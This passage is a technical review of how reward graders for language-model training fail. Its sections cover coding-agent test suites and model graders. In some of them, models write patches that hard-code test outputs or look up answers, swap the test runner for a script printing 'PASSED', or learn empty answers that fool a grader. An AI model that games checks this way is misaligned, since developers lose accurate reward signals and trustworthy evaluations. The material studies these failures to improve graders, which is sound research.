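Ordinary language caused the most errors, as when the reference answer is "Any odd number of participants" and the model's answer is "odd". Formatting came next, followed by notation, such as $k < -5$ for the interval $(-\infty, -5)$. A few of the listed errors are debatable. Xu and colleagues treat 1.3% as equivalent to 1.27%, but whether it is depends on how much precision the question asked for. A relative tolerance wide enough to accept it, about 2.4%, would also accept any year from 1887 to 1977 for the bridge.

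These errors waste training data. In GRPO runs on 5,000 hard problems, Prime Verifier found no right answer in about half of the groups early in training, compared with 35% for the language-model reviewers. The groups that account for this difference should have contributed to training but had no effect.

Xu and colleagues then added TinyV, a small model grader that re-examines only the rejected answers. On a test of answers that are hard to check, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.7% with TinyV and 58.6% without it. On three standard tests, the differences were between −1.2 and +1.0 points. The team chose training questions on which Prime Verifier was known to fail, so a typical question set would probably benefit less.

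### Software tests and the programs they let through

A test suite has no single reference answer to compare with, so its errors come from untested behaviour and from requirements that the task description doesn't include. *SWE-ABS* (2026) divides untested behaviour into coverage gaps, where no test runs the affected code, and semantic blind spots, where a test runs the code but checks it too superficially.

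Both matter for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problem reports from open-source Python projects that people screened for quality. The model reads a report and writes a patch, a set of code changes. The grader then runs hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. In one task, the developers changed how the Django web framework encodes apostrophes for web pages and updated the function that decodes them. A patch that changes only the encoding leaves the decoding function broken. *Probe to Generate* (2026) points out that such a patch passes every test because none of them runs the code that processes web addresses.

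OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers switch to a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro. Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

The audit began with an automated filter that read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before they looked at the filter's analysis. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all tasks), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody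 reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, so the true share may be higher.

OpenAI describes four main faults:

- tests that insist on details of the code that the instructions don't specify
- instructions that leave out a requirement the tests enforce
- tests that cover too little, so an incomplete fix passes
- instructions that mislead the model or contradict the tests.

Low test coverage is the only fault that lets incorrect programs pass. The engineers chose it as the most common fault for 9.4% of the collection, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The other faults mostly make correct programs fail, which is bad for a benchmark and at least as bad for a training reward.

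The collection's maintainers had already begun repairs. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged problems. Of those 480 tasks, 223 needed changes only to their grading files, such as running the relevant tests instead of the whole project's, so not all 480 were broken. When the team edited an instruction after a flag, a second engineer wrote a solution from the new text alone, and the team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good way to look for false negatives because the second engineer had never seen the official fix.

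The original grader also ran in the same environment as the agent, so an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks. The repaired version copies the agent's patch into a clean environment before testing it.

### Attacking the tests on purpose

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked only for false positives. Claude Sonnet 4 received 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, along with the tests and part of each official fix, and tried to write patches that would pass without solving the problem. Of its 127 patches, 25 passed, across 14 of the 49 tasks.

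The first version of the paper therefore reported that 14 tasks, or 28.6%, accepted a wrong patch. But on three of them, the supposedly wrong patches were the official fix, in one case with a trivial change of wording. Rajan then ran the remaining patches and the official fixes on the same inputs and compared the results, which left 11 tasks, or 22.4%. An attacker trying to write an incorrect program can accidentally write a correct one, especially when the fix is short.

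A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found such patches for 57.8% of the tasks on average, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The stronger attacker's rate fell to 32.0% when Rajan withheld the official fix, which a model in training wouldn't see either. A patch that behaves differently from the official fix is not always wrong. If only differences on inputs that the problem report describes count, the rates are 8.2% for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger one when it could see the fix.

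Some of the patches were plainly fake. One returned the exact value the test expected for every input of a certain type, and another worked only for the file names in the test. Agents also produce such patches when not told to cheat, though less often. Rajan examined 873 patches from the data used to train a coding model. All had passed their tests and differed in wording from the official fix. A model reviewer judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong. One of the 60 detected the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table.

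Writing tests that block these patches is difficult. Of 105 model-written tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the official fix, so they would have rejected a correct program. In one run, a model judge reported that 7 of 8 tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only 1. A new test should go into the suite only if the official fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. The repaired SWE-Bench Pro still needs more tests, because a later attack with Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Dan and colleagues' engineers had dropped the tasks they found with weak tests instead of writing new tests for them.

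Rajan also tested graders of scientific results with a method close to Xin's. Rajan took the correct output, damaged it in a known way, such as by scaling it or adding noise, and sent it to the grader. Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong output, and deliberate attacks had not exposed the flaw in any of the five. One of them gave full marks to a table whose key values were not numbers.

### Whether stronger tests train a better model

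Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether a model trained on weak tests learns to write worse programs. The main comparison and criterion for success were fixed before the training data existed. Two groups of five runs, each 400 steps long, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection. One group earned rewards on the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other on about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise.

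Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the larger set. This check takes little compute, and it predicted where the weak tests would reward failing programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean an identical ranking of the exercises). On exercises the check had flagged as having weak tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the others. The check and the outcome both rely on the larger set, so errors that the larger set also misses don't show up in the correlation. The result does show that the problem stays in the same exercises once training begins.

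Rewards were 8.37 percentage points higher in the weak-test group than in the strong-test group, so a developer who watched only the training scores would have preferred the worse tests. On 292 exercises kept out of training, the strong-test group scored 0.20 points higher. The 95% upper limit on its advantage was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable.

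One possible explanation is that many of the rewarded "wrong" programs were correct. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. The rest included programs rejected because the generated tests were defective or used invalid inputs. The wrong programs also resembled those of the untrained model, and their share of the rewards did not grow. It also did not grow in an 800-step follow-up with two other small models, although a moderate rise could have gone undetected in one of them.

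The result is reassuring for short exercises, small models and brief training, but it doesn't show that false positives are harmless. Training raised held-out pass rates by only 1.6 to 2.9 points in either group, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a substantial part of the gain. A more capable model with more time to explore might also find mistakes that the untrained model never makes, such as Rajan's lookup table.

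In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real software projects. They audited SWE-Gym, a training collection, by having models write alternative fixes that followed the task's instructions but differed from the official fix in some detail. They counted a task as faulty if its tests rejected a reasonable alternative. Unlike Xin's rewrites, these fixes require a judgement about what is reasonable, and models made most of those judgements. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had tests that rejected a correct fix. For one of these tasks, adding one sentence to the instructions raised the number of successful attempts from 0 to 7 out of 8.

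The team trained a 9-billion-parameter model on sets of 512 tasks matched for difficulty. Replacing the faulty tasks raised its scores on two held-out benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points. Dropping the tasks that the untrained model never solved, a common shortcut, did not produce this gain, because those tasks rarely affected training. Adding tests meant to catch wrong patches made no detectable difference, but these tests caught only a quarter of the known false positives.

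Competitive programming may be different, because a contest problem states exactly what a program must output. A new test is therefore less likely to reject a right answer than a test written for a loosely worded problem report. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) replaced about 100 rather similar tests per problem with a more varied set of about 200, and reports fewer false positives and better generalisation after training.

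On present evidence, developers of coding agents should first repair the tasks that reject correct fixes. They can strengthen weak tests selectively, since 18 of the 250 exercises in Zhang's experiment accounted for about half of the rewarded failures. The check before training can flag many of these exercises, but someone still has to read the failing programs, because sometimes the extra tests are wrong.

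## Model graders given the reference answer

A rule-based checker rejects a right answer when its programmer didn't foresee the form of the answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a question about the number of points where the diagonals of an $n$-sided polygon cross. The reference answer was $\binom{n}{4}$, and the checker rejected the model's answer of $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$, although the two are equal. In another case, a checker rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4.

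Some developers therefore have a language model compare the answer with the reference. ByteDance did this for its reasoning model Seed1.5-Thinking (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *VerifyBench*). A language model can also take the question into account. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a reference answer of 1 + π, for which 1 + 3.14 may or may not be acceptable, depending on what the question asked for.

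### The prompt and the verdict

Yan and colleagues give the grader the question, the reference answer and the whole response. They instruct it in the prompt to compare only the final results, to ignore mistakes in the working, and not to check the reference answer. Two answers count as the same if one can be converted into the other, and the grader should overlook "irrelevant details" such as units and rounding. The grader writes an analysis and ends with a line containing "Yes" or "No", which a program turns into a score of 1 or 0.

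The wording of the prompt affects which mistakes the grader makes. An instruction to ignore units lets the grader accept a correct answer that leaves out "metres", but a grader that took the instruction literally would also accept 500 feet for 500 metres.

Other graders skip the analysis and output only the verdict. xVerify, a family of small models trained for grading, works this way.

### Scores on fixed test sets

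The strongest evidence for model graders comes from tests in which people have already judged the responses. Yan and colleagues took 1,000 questions from 41 sources and paired each with one right and one wrong response, so guessing would score 50%. At least two people checked every response. The best grader, OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss-120b, scored 95.9%, while the rule-based checker math-verify scored 67.0%.

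That gap overstates how much a model grader would help on a maths dataset. On questions with numerical answers, math-verify scored 85.6% and gpt-oss-120b 98.0%. Math-verify, which was built for mathematics, did hardly better than guessing on answers in words. Model graders also rely heavily on the reference answer. Without it, the score of Qwen3-32B, another strong grader, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

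Yan and colleagues also made a harder test from 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. Of these responses, 709 were wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would score 70.9%. The best graders scored 87.9%. Qwen3-32B scored 71.8%, but it was at a disadvantage because it was one of the five models whose disagreements were used to select the responses. On the main test, the team found that typical mistakes included rejecting a list of values because it was in a different order, or an expression because it hadn't been simplified.

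### From a better grader to a worse model

Huang and colleagues tested graders on a fixed set of responses and then in training. The fixed set contained 8,000 responses to questions from four maths datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The rule-based checkers again produced few false positives, but on the hardest dataset they rejected 12% to 22% of the correct answers. They also did worse on responses from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers.

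The team then gave model graders the answers that math-verify had rejected. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters recovered 49% of the correct answers among them. Fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own gradings that agreed with GPT-4o's raised this to 62%, and raised the share of its accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

During training, math-verify scored each answer first, and a model grader then re-examined only the answers math-verify had rejected, as TinyV does. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on three datasets. The table gives each run's best score, in per cent, on tests outside the training data. General-verifier is a fine-tuned grader from another team.

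| Grader | Maths tests after training on DeepScaleR | Maths tests after training on Skywork-OR1 | Science test after training on WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| math-verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| math-verify, then the 1.5B model | 57.3 | not run | not run |
| math-verify, then the fine-tuned 1.5B model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| math-verify, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

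The model graders that were not exploited improved on the rules by 1.9 to 3.6 points. The fine-tuned 1.5B grader hardly improved on the rules in one run and did worse in the other two. On DeepScaleR, its rewards jumped after about 450 steps, while the share of answers that GPT-4o graded as correct fell. The model being trained had learned to give meaningless answers, some only one character long, that the fine-tuned grader accepted. The rewards diverged from GPT-4o's grading after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on the science questions. Even the trained model's best score on the science test was slightly below its score before training.

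### Why the fixed set gave no warning

The fixed set contained answers that models had written while trying to solve the problem. It included no meaningless answers, so a grader that accepts such answers would not score lower on it. When Huang and colleagues later tested the fine-tuned grader on 13 kinds of deliberately bad answer, it accepted 29.5% of those that consisted of an empty symbol.

Training shifts the model's answers towards whatever the grader accepts. Suppose the model solves a hard question 20% of the time, and the grader accepts a meaningless answer 30% of the time. Meaningless answers then get a higher average reward than real attempts, so GRPO makes them more likely. On an easy question that the model solves 80% of the time, they get a lower average reward. Training therefore favours exploitation first on the hardest questions, but because the same meaningless answer can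 be given to any question, exploitation can spread to easier ones.

A flaw in a grader does no harm until the model in training produces an answer that exploits it. The 1.5B grader accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols even before fine-tuning, yet the model trained with it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model was too weak to discover the flaw. Chance may also matter. Their training scored 8,192 answers per step, so an answer that the model gives once in 100,000 attempts would appear about every 12 steps, but one that it gives once in ten million would probably not appear in several hundred steps. A grader that was not exploited in one run may therefore fail in a longer one, or with a model that explores more.

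Yan and colleagues' training experiment seems to contradict this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with five different graders, and those that scored higher on the fixed test generally produced larger gains. The weakest could even make the model worse. But these graders' test scores ranged from 61% to 95%, so some were giving very poor rewards, whereas Huang and colleagues compared graders that were much closer in accuracy. Yan and colleagues also say that their test cannot identify reward hacking. A fixed test is a good way to rule out an inaccurate grader, but a high score on it is weak evidence of how the grader will respond to new answers.

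### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many model graders, including leading commercial models of the time, sometimes accept answers with no content, even when given the reference answer. The researchers noticed this when one of their own training runs collapsed.

They fix this by training the grader on such answers, labelled as wrong. They started with 160,000 graded responses from an earlier project, picked 20,000 at random, and had a model write a new solution to each question. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually announces what the solution will do, and labelled it wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these 20,000 examples and the original 160,000. None of the empty answers in their tests appeared in the training data.

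Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the empty answers on average. A version trained only on the 160,000 ordinary examples accepted 1.1%, and the version with the extra negatives accepted 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, and the negatives removed most of the remaining errors. In the worst case, one type of empty answer on one dataset, the negatives reduced acceptance from 11.5% to 2.9%. They had little effect on ordinary accuracy. On Yan and colleagues' main test, the grader scored 94.5% with the negatives and 95.0% without them, and on the harder test it did slightly better with them. However, the negatives were all openings of solutions, and Zhao and colleagues leave it to others to study phrases that typically come at the end.

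Leaving the question out of the prompt also greatly reduces false acceptances in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 78.7% of empty answers to problems from the MATH dataset when the prompt included the question, and 2.8% when it included only the answer and the reference. This may be because a model given the question starts to solve it, reaches the reference answer itself and then accepts the response. On general reasoning questions, leaving out the question only reduced the rate from 62.3% to 50.1%, and many answers to those questions can't be graded without it.

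This may explain why Huang and colleagues found the same model much harder to fool. It accepted only 1.2% of their bad answers on average. Their prompt for graders without special training left out the question and said to reject nonsense, while their prompt for fine-tuned graders included the question. The difference between the 1.5B model's results before and after fine-tuning may therefore partly reflect the different prompts. The question can't be the whole explanation, though, since general-verifier was also given it and nobody reported exploitation in its runs.

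The newest graders in these tests date from 2025, so the rates may be quite different for models in late 2026. A developer can easily check a particular grader by giving it 300 real questions paired with empty answers. If it rejects all 300, its true acceptance rate for that kind of answer is probably no more than 1%, by the same $3/n$ rule used for a clean sample of an answer key. This result applies only to the kind of answer sampled, so the test needs to include several kinds.

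### When the grader disagrees with the key

A grader that rejects every empty answer may still not follow the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing reference answers with wrong ones. For each question they had two responses, one that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. A grader that follows its instructions should accept whichever response matches the reference it is given. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name. Others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5, and the team kept only those that all thirteen graders in the study considered wrong.

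Randomly replacing the reference answers to a set of science questions cut GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. The team read 50 cases in which GPT-4o changed from a correct verdict to an incorrect one when told to reason first. In all 50, its reasoning used world knowledge to override the reference.

Plausible replacements better resemble the errors in a real answer key. The table gives their results on the science questions, where the graders generally had the most trouble. A grader that always followed the reference would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second.

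| Grader | Accepted the response that matched the wrong reference | Accepted the true answer, which contradicted the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.2% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 97.2% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 3.6% |

GPT-4o often rejected the false answer, while Qwen2.5-72B usually accepted both answers. GPT-5 followed the reference almost every time, and its accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any dataset. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't remove the problem. That is true of the model sizes they compared within each family, but their GPT-5 results suggest that the best models have much less of it. A developer may still use a small or old model for grading to save money, since a training run needs millions of verdicts.

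Instructions help only partly. With random replacements on the science questions, telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason first raised the loss to 66.2 points, although reasoning reduced the loss with plausible replacements.

This means a model grader may silently correct for a wrong key during training. In the earlier group of eight answers to the bridge question, two gave the right year, 1932, and three matched the wrong key, 1931. A grader that relies on its own knowledge over the key accepts only the two correct answers, and each gets an advantage of +1.73. If a rule-based checker runs first, it accepts the three answers that match the key and passes the other five to the model grader, which may accept the two that give 1932. In that case, all five accepted answers get +0.77, so training reinforces the right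 and wrong answers equally.

The same tendency can make a grader overrule a correct key. If the grader has learned the wrong year from a popular website, it may reject the answer 1932 even when that matches the key. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this is less common. For questions that each grader had answered differently from the original key, they compared how accurately it graded against that key and against its own answer. Accuracy was nearly the same. Graders may have learned their wrong answers less strongly than their correct ones. The study also found that graders overruled the key less often on facts that change quickly, which models tend to learn less well. But the test used questions from public datasets, and graders could overrule the key more often when an error is widespread on the web.

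When a grader silently corrects for a wrong reference answer, the error stays in the key, and the reward for the same response can change when the developer switches graders. It is better for the grader to judge separately whether the response agrees with the reference and whether the reference looks right. Only the first judgment should affect the reward. The second goes into a log, and a person or an independent source settles any disagreement between the grader and the key. A program can also search the log for questions on which the grader accepted two incompatible answers, such as 1931 and 1932. The grader must have been wrong to accept at least one of them, and the key may also be wrong.

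### Choosing a set-up

When a program can compare answers, rule-based checks should run first, and the model should grade only the answers they reject. On DeepScaleR questions, Huang and colleagues' untuned 1.5B grader alone accepted only 77.4% of correct answers, because small reasoning models can overthink simple matches. Math-verify, a rule-based checker, accepted 93.5%, and the two together accepted 96.8%. Adding the model grader made training take about a quarter longer.

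This arrangement has two gaps. The model never checks answers that the rules accept, so it can't correct a rule-based checker that accepts 10,001 for 10,000. Empty answers that the rules reject also go to the model, which may accept them. A short filter between the two stages can catch many of these, for instance by rejecting any answer without a number when the reference is a number.

Some datasets hardly need the second stage. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models with both types of grader and found that a strong model grader matters most when the answers are hard to verify. It suggests that the grader matters less on DeepScaleR because many of that dataset's answers are plain numbers from competitions. Huang and colleagues still gained 2.3 points on DeepScaleR, so counting how many right answers the rules reject can help in deciding whether to add the second stage.

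Showing the grader the full response instead of only the final answer seems to make little difference to accuracy. Li, Li and colleagues' *VerifyBench* (2025), a separate test from Yan and colleagues' test of the same name, contains almost 4,000 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Experts labelled the responses, which averaged over 4,500 tokens. The largest xVerify model was right 89.1% of the time when it saw only the final answer and 91.0% when it saw the full response. The full response can help when the program that extracts the answer makes a mistake, but it also gives the model in training more room to write something persuasive. In Huang and colleagues' tests, one mathematics model accepted 61.6% of the bad answers that came with an explanation. Showing only the final answer is therefore the safer default for training, with the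 question included only when the comparison depends on it.

Dedicated and general graders are closer in accuracy. With the full response and room to reason, the general model Qwen3-14B was right 91.1% of the time in Li and colleagues' test, and the largest xVerify model 90.9%. The xVerify models were much stricter in mathematics, accepting only 54% to 65% of right answers. Yet one of them accepted 93% to 99% in Huang and colleagues' mathematics data. The two tests used different questions and forms of response, so a developer needs to try a grader on answers from the model it will score.

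Graders that output only a verdict tend to be harder to manipulate. An xVerify model with 3 billion parameters accepted at most 1.1% of any main kind of bad answer that Huang and colleagues tried, while general-verifier, which reasons first, accepted up to 28.5%. When the team used the xVerify model as the second-stage grader in training on DeepScaleR, the rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. The trained model scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 20.4% for the best of the earlier DeepScaleR runs. The team thinks that a bad answer can steer a grader's reasoning when it is written out. That is plausible, but the graders also differed in size and training data, and the training result comes from a single run.

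Developers can use any grader's mistakes to improve the grading rules. *AutoVerifier* records recurring errors and turns each into code or an addition to the grader's prompt. It adopts a change only after replaying earlier cases and confirming that none gets worse. A rule that people can read, edit or remove can then handle a form of answer that once needed a model's judgement.

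## Model graders without a reference answer

Many questions have no recorded answer, so a model grader has to judge for itself whether a response is right. Yan and colleagues found that model graders are less accurate without a reference. The graders do especially badly on questions they couldn't have answered themselves.

### Checking and solving

There is good reason to expect a grader to work without a reference answer, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A grader can also run code, search for sources, or spend much longer on a response than the model spent writing it.

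Some answers can be checked only by solving the problem again. Suppose the question is how many ways eight people can sit at a round table, where only the order around the table matters. The right answer is 7! = 5,040, but a model that counts rotations as different arrangements answers 8! = 40,320. A grader has to count the arrangements itself to catch the error, and if it makes the same mistake, it accepts the wrong answer. Showing the grader the model's working may not help, because a fluent derivation can lead it into the same mistake.

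Judging a program by reading it falls between these cases. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained graders to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. The team had already run the programs on about 25 tests per problem, and rewarded the graders for picking the program that passed them all. The graders therefore learned from test results but had no reference when judging.

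Writing out long reasoning before giving a verdict was essential for the largest graders (14 billion parameters), especially when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests, but it did little for the smallest (1.5 billion). Voting among several verdicts from the same grader gave only modest gains. Extra thinking seems to help a grader that is already capable, but it can't make up for a lack of ability. The task was also easier than most grading in one respect, since every list contained a correct program. When a model in training attempts a hard question, all eight of its answers may be wrong.

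### Questions the grader can't answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a grader needs to be able to answer a question to grade responses to it. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or unsure. The team dropped the 14% of responses on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

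Five of the six models then served as graders. Because each had also answered the questions, the team could separate the questions a grader had got right from those it had got wrong. They measured agreement with the human markers by Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement and the grader agrees 80% of the time, kappa is 0.6. The table gives kappa for graders that saw one response at a time.

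| Grader | Had answered correctly, no reference | Had answered correctly, expert reference | Had answered wrongly, no reference | Had answered wrongly, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

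Without a reference, the graders did little better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. These questions are probably harder to grade in general, but an expert's reference restored most of the agreement on them, so their difficulty can't explain the result. Qwen 2.5 7B with a reference did better than GPT-4o without one. Some of the individual figures are imprecise (GPT-4o's is 0.16 ± 0.14), but the pattern is the same for all five graders. It is weakest for Yi, which graded both kinds of question poorly.

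A grader can also write its own answer first and use that as the reference. In a second test, GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two responses. Writing its own reference raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on the questions it could answer and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it couldn't. The drop is not much bigger than the margin of error, but it is what one would expect if writing an answer makes the grader stick more firmly to its opinion, right or wrong.

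A model can draft the reference answers, which saves experts some time, but a person still has to check them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the graders' overall kappa was 0.69 with expert references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to be wrong. When the team examined the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the existing test, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

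These results are a problem for training because a question is most useful when the model in training sometimes fails it, and a grader of similar ability will often fail it too. Current graders can answer far more questions than the older ones in the study, but developers also train current models on harder questions. A grader's usefulness therefore depends on how far it is ahead of the model it scores, or on whether it has tools that the model lacked.

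### Graders that share the model's mistakes

Krumdick and colleagues found that graders accepted more wrong responses when the responses were their own. This bias was largest when the graders had no reference answer or had written the reference themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) shows that grading with a different model may not solve the problem, because the two models may be too similar.

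The similarity measure CAPA has the same form as kappa, where $p_o$ is how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions, and $p_e$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would do so. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with ten options. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, and they would choose the same wrong option on a ninth of that 4%. Chance agreement is then about 64.4%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.644)/(1 − 0.644), or about 0.30. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to the options, not only their final choices.

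Nine graders marked free-text answers from 39 models as "correct" or "wrong" without reference answers. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Graders passed more answers from models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since a more accurate model should score higher and will also resemble an accurate grader. With the models' accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every grader.

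In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the free-text answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. If accuracy was about the same on the free-text version, the grader accepted at least half of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers (30 of every 59) and about a third of Llama-3.1-70B's (16 of every 49). These shares would be higher if the grader also rejected some right answers.

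Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. If this trend has continued since 2024, when most of those models came out, a panel of strong graders provides less independent evidence than its size implies. But stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so two of them may have fewer wrong answers in common even though a larger proportion of their errors coincide. Agreement between models can also be very good evidence, as it was in Yue and Vance's search for errors in the MMLU answer key, as long as the models don't share the mistake.

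Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned a stronger model on answers from a weaker one. Over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model improved more when the two had been less similar. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. These results are all correlations, and fine-tuning on answers differs from reinforcement learning. Even so, a developer choosing between two equally accurate graders has a reason to measure how similar each is to the model in training and choose the less similar one.

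### Errors planted in policy papers

Recent results on finding errors in research papers are far more encouraging. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's project at the University of Zurich had used AI to produce 1,000 papers on the effects of government policies, too many to review by hand, so they needed automatic checks. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), they classified the errors that such papers can contain, calling the classification CRED, and measured how many known errors a model could find.

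The first reasoning models detected around 30% of errors, a measure called recall. Eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

These graders also had no reference answer, yet they did much better than those in *No Free Labels*. This must be partly because the models are two years newer, but the task is also different. A planted error can leave traces in the paper, such as a percentage in the text that doesn't match the table, and a grader may be able to find those without knowing the policy's true effect. The benchmark covers only the types of error in its classification. A paper could contain none of them and still reach a false conclusion, for instance because the original data were wrong.

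Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so a model that objected to every sentence would have perfect recall. The benchmark therefore tests precision separately, as the share of a model's objections that are valid. An expert had to judge the objections, because an objection to a passage without a planted error may still identify a real mistake. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran this test on Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. The 99% result is from its successor, so the two results describe different graders.

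A grader that rejects a right answer during training produces a false negative. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are right, and a grader rejects 99 of the 100 wrong ones but also 10% of the right ones. It rejects 189 responses in total, and nearly half of them (90) are right. Before using such a grader for rewards, a developer would need to know both how many wrong answers it catches and how many right answers it rejects.

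Recall also falls when a paper contains more than one error. This does little harm if a single error is enough to fail the paper, but it would distort a reward that deducts points for each error. The models' stated confidence was too unreliable to use for choosing which papers a person should review.

### Rewards from a model's agreement with itself

Some training methods don't use a separate grader. In a majority-vote reward, a program takes the most common answer in a group as the reference and gives 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest.

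Majority voting can work well at first. If a model answers a two-choice question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of nine independent attempts is right 73% of the time. On open questions, voting can work even when the model is right less often. If the model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 10%, the right answer will usually win the vote.

By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when the model's most common answer is wrong. If the model chooses between two answers and picks the right one 40% of the time, the majority of nine attempts is right only 27% of the time. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, so the next vote is even less likely to be right.

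Suppose a model is trained on 100 questions, each with two possible answers. It initially gets 70 of them right 60% of the time and the other 30 right 40% of the time, so its accuracy is 54%. If training continues until the model always gives the answer that was most common at the start, accuracy rises to 70%. With 30 questions of the first kind and 70 of the second, accuracy instead falls from 46% to 30%. The rewards rise to their maximum in both cases. Once every group is unanimous, all the advantages are zero and training has no further effect.

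In the earlier group of eight answers about the bridge, the vote selects the wrong year, 1931, because three answers give it and only two give 1932. Every answer then gets the same advantage as it did with the incorrect answer key, but this time no error in a document is needed. If a later group has seven answers of 1931 and one of 1932, the right answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the largest penalty possible in a group of eight.

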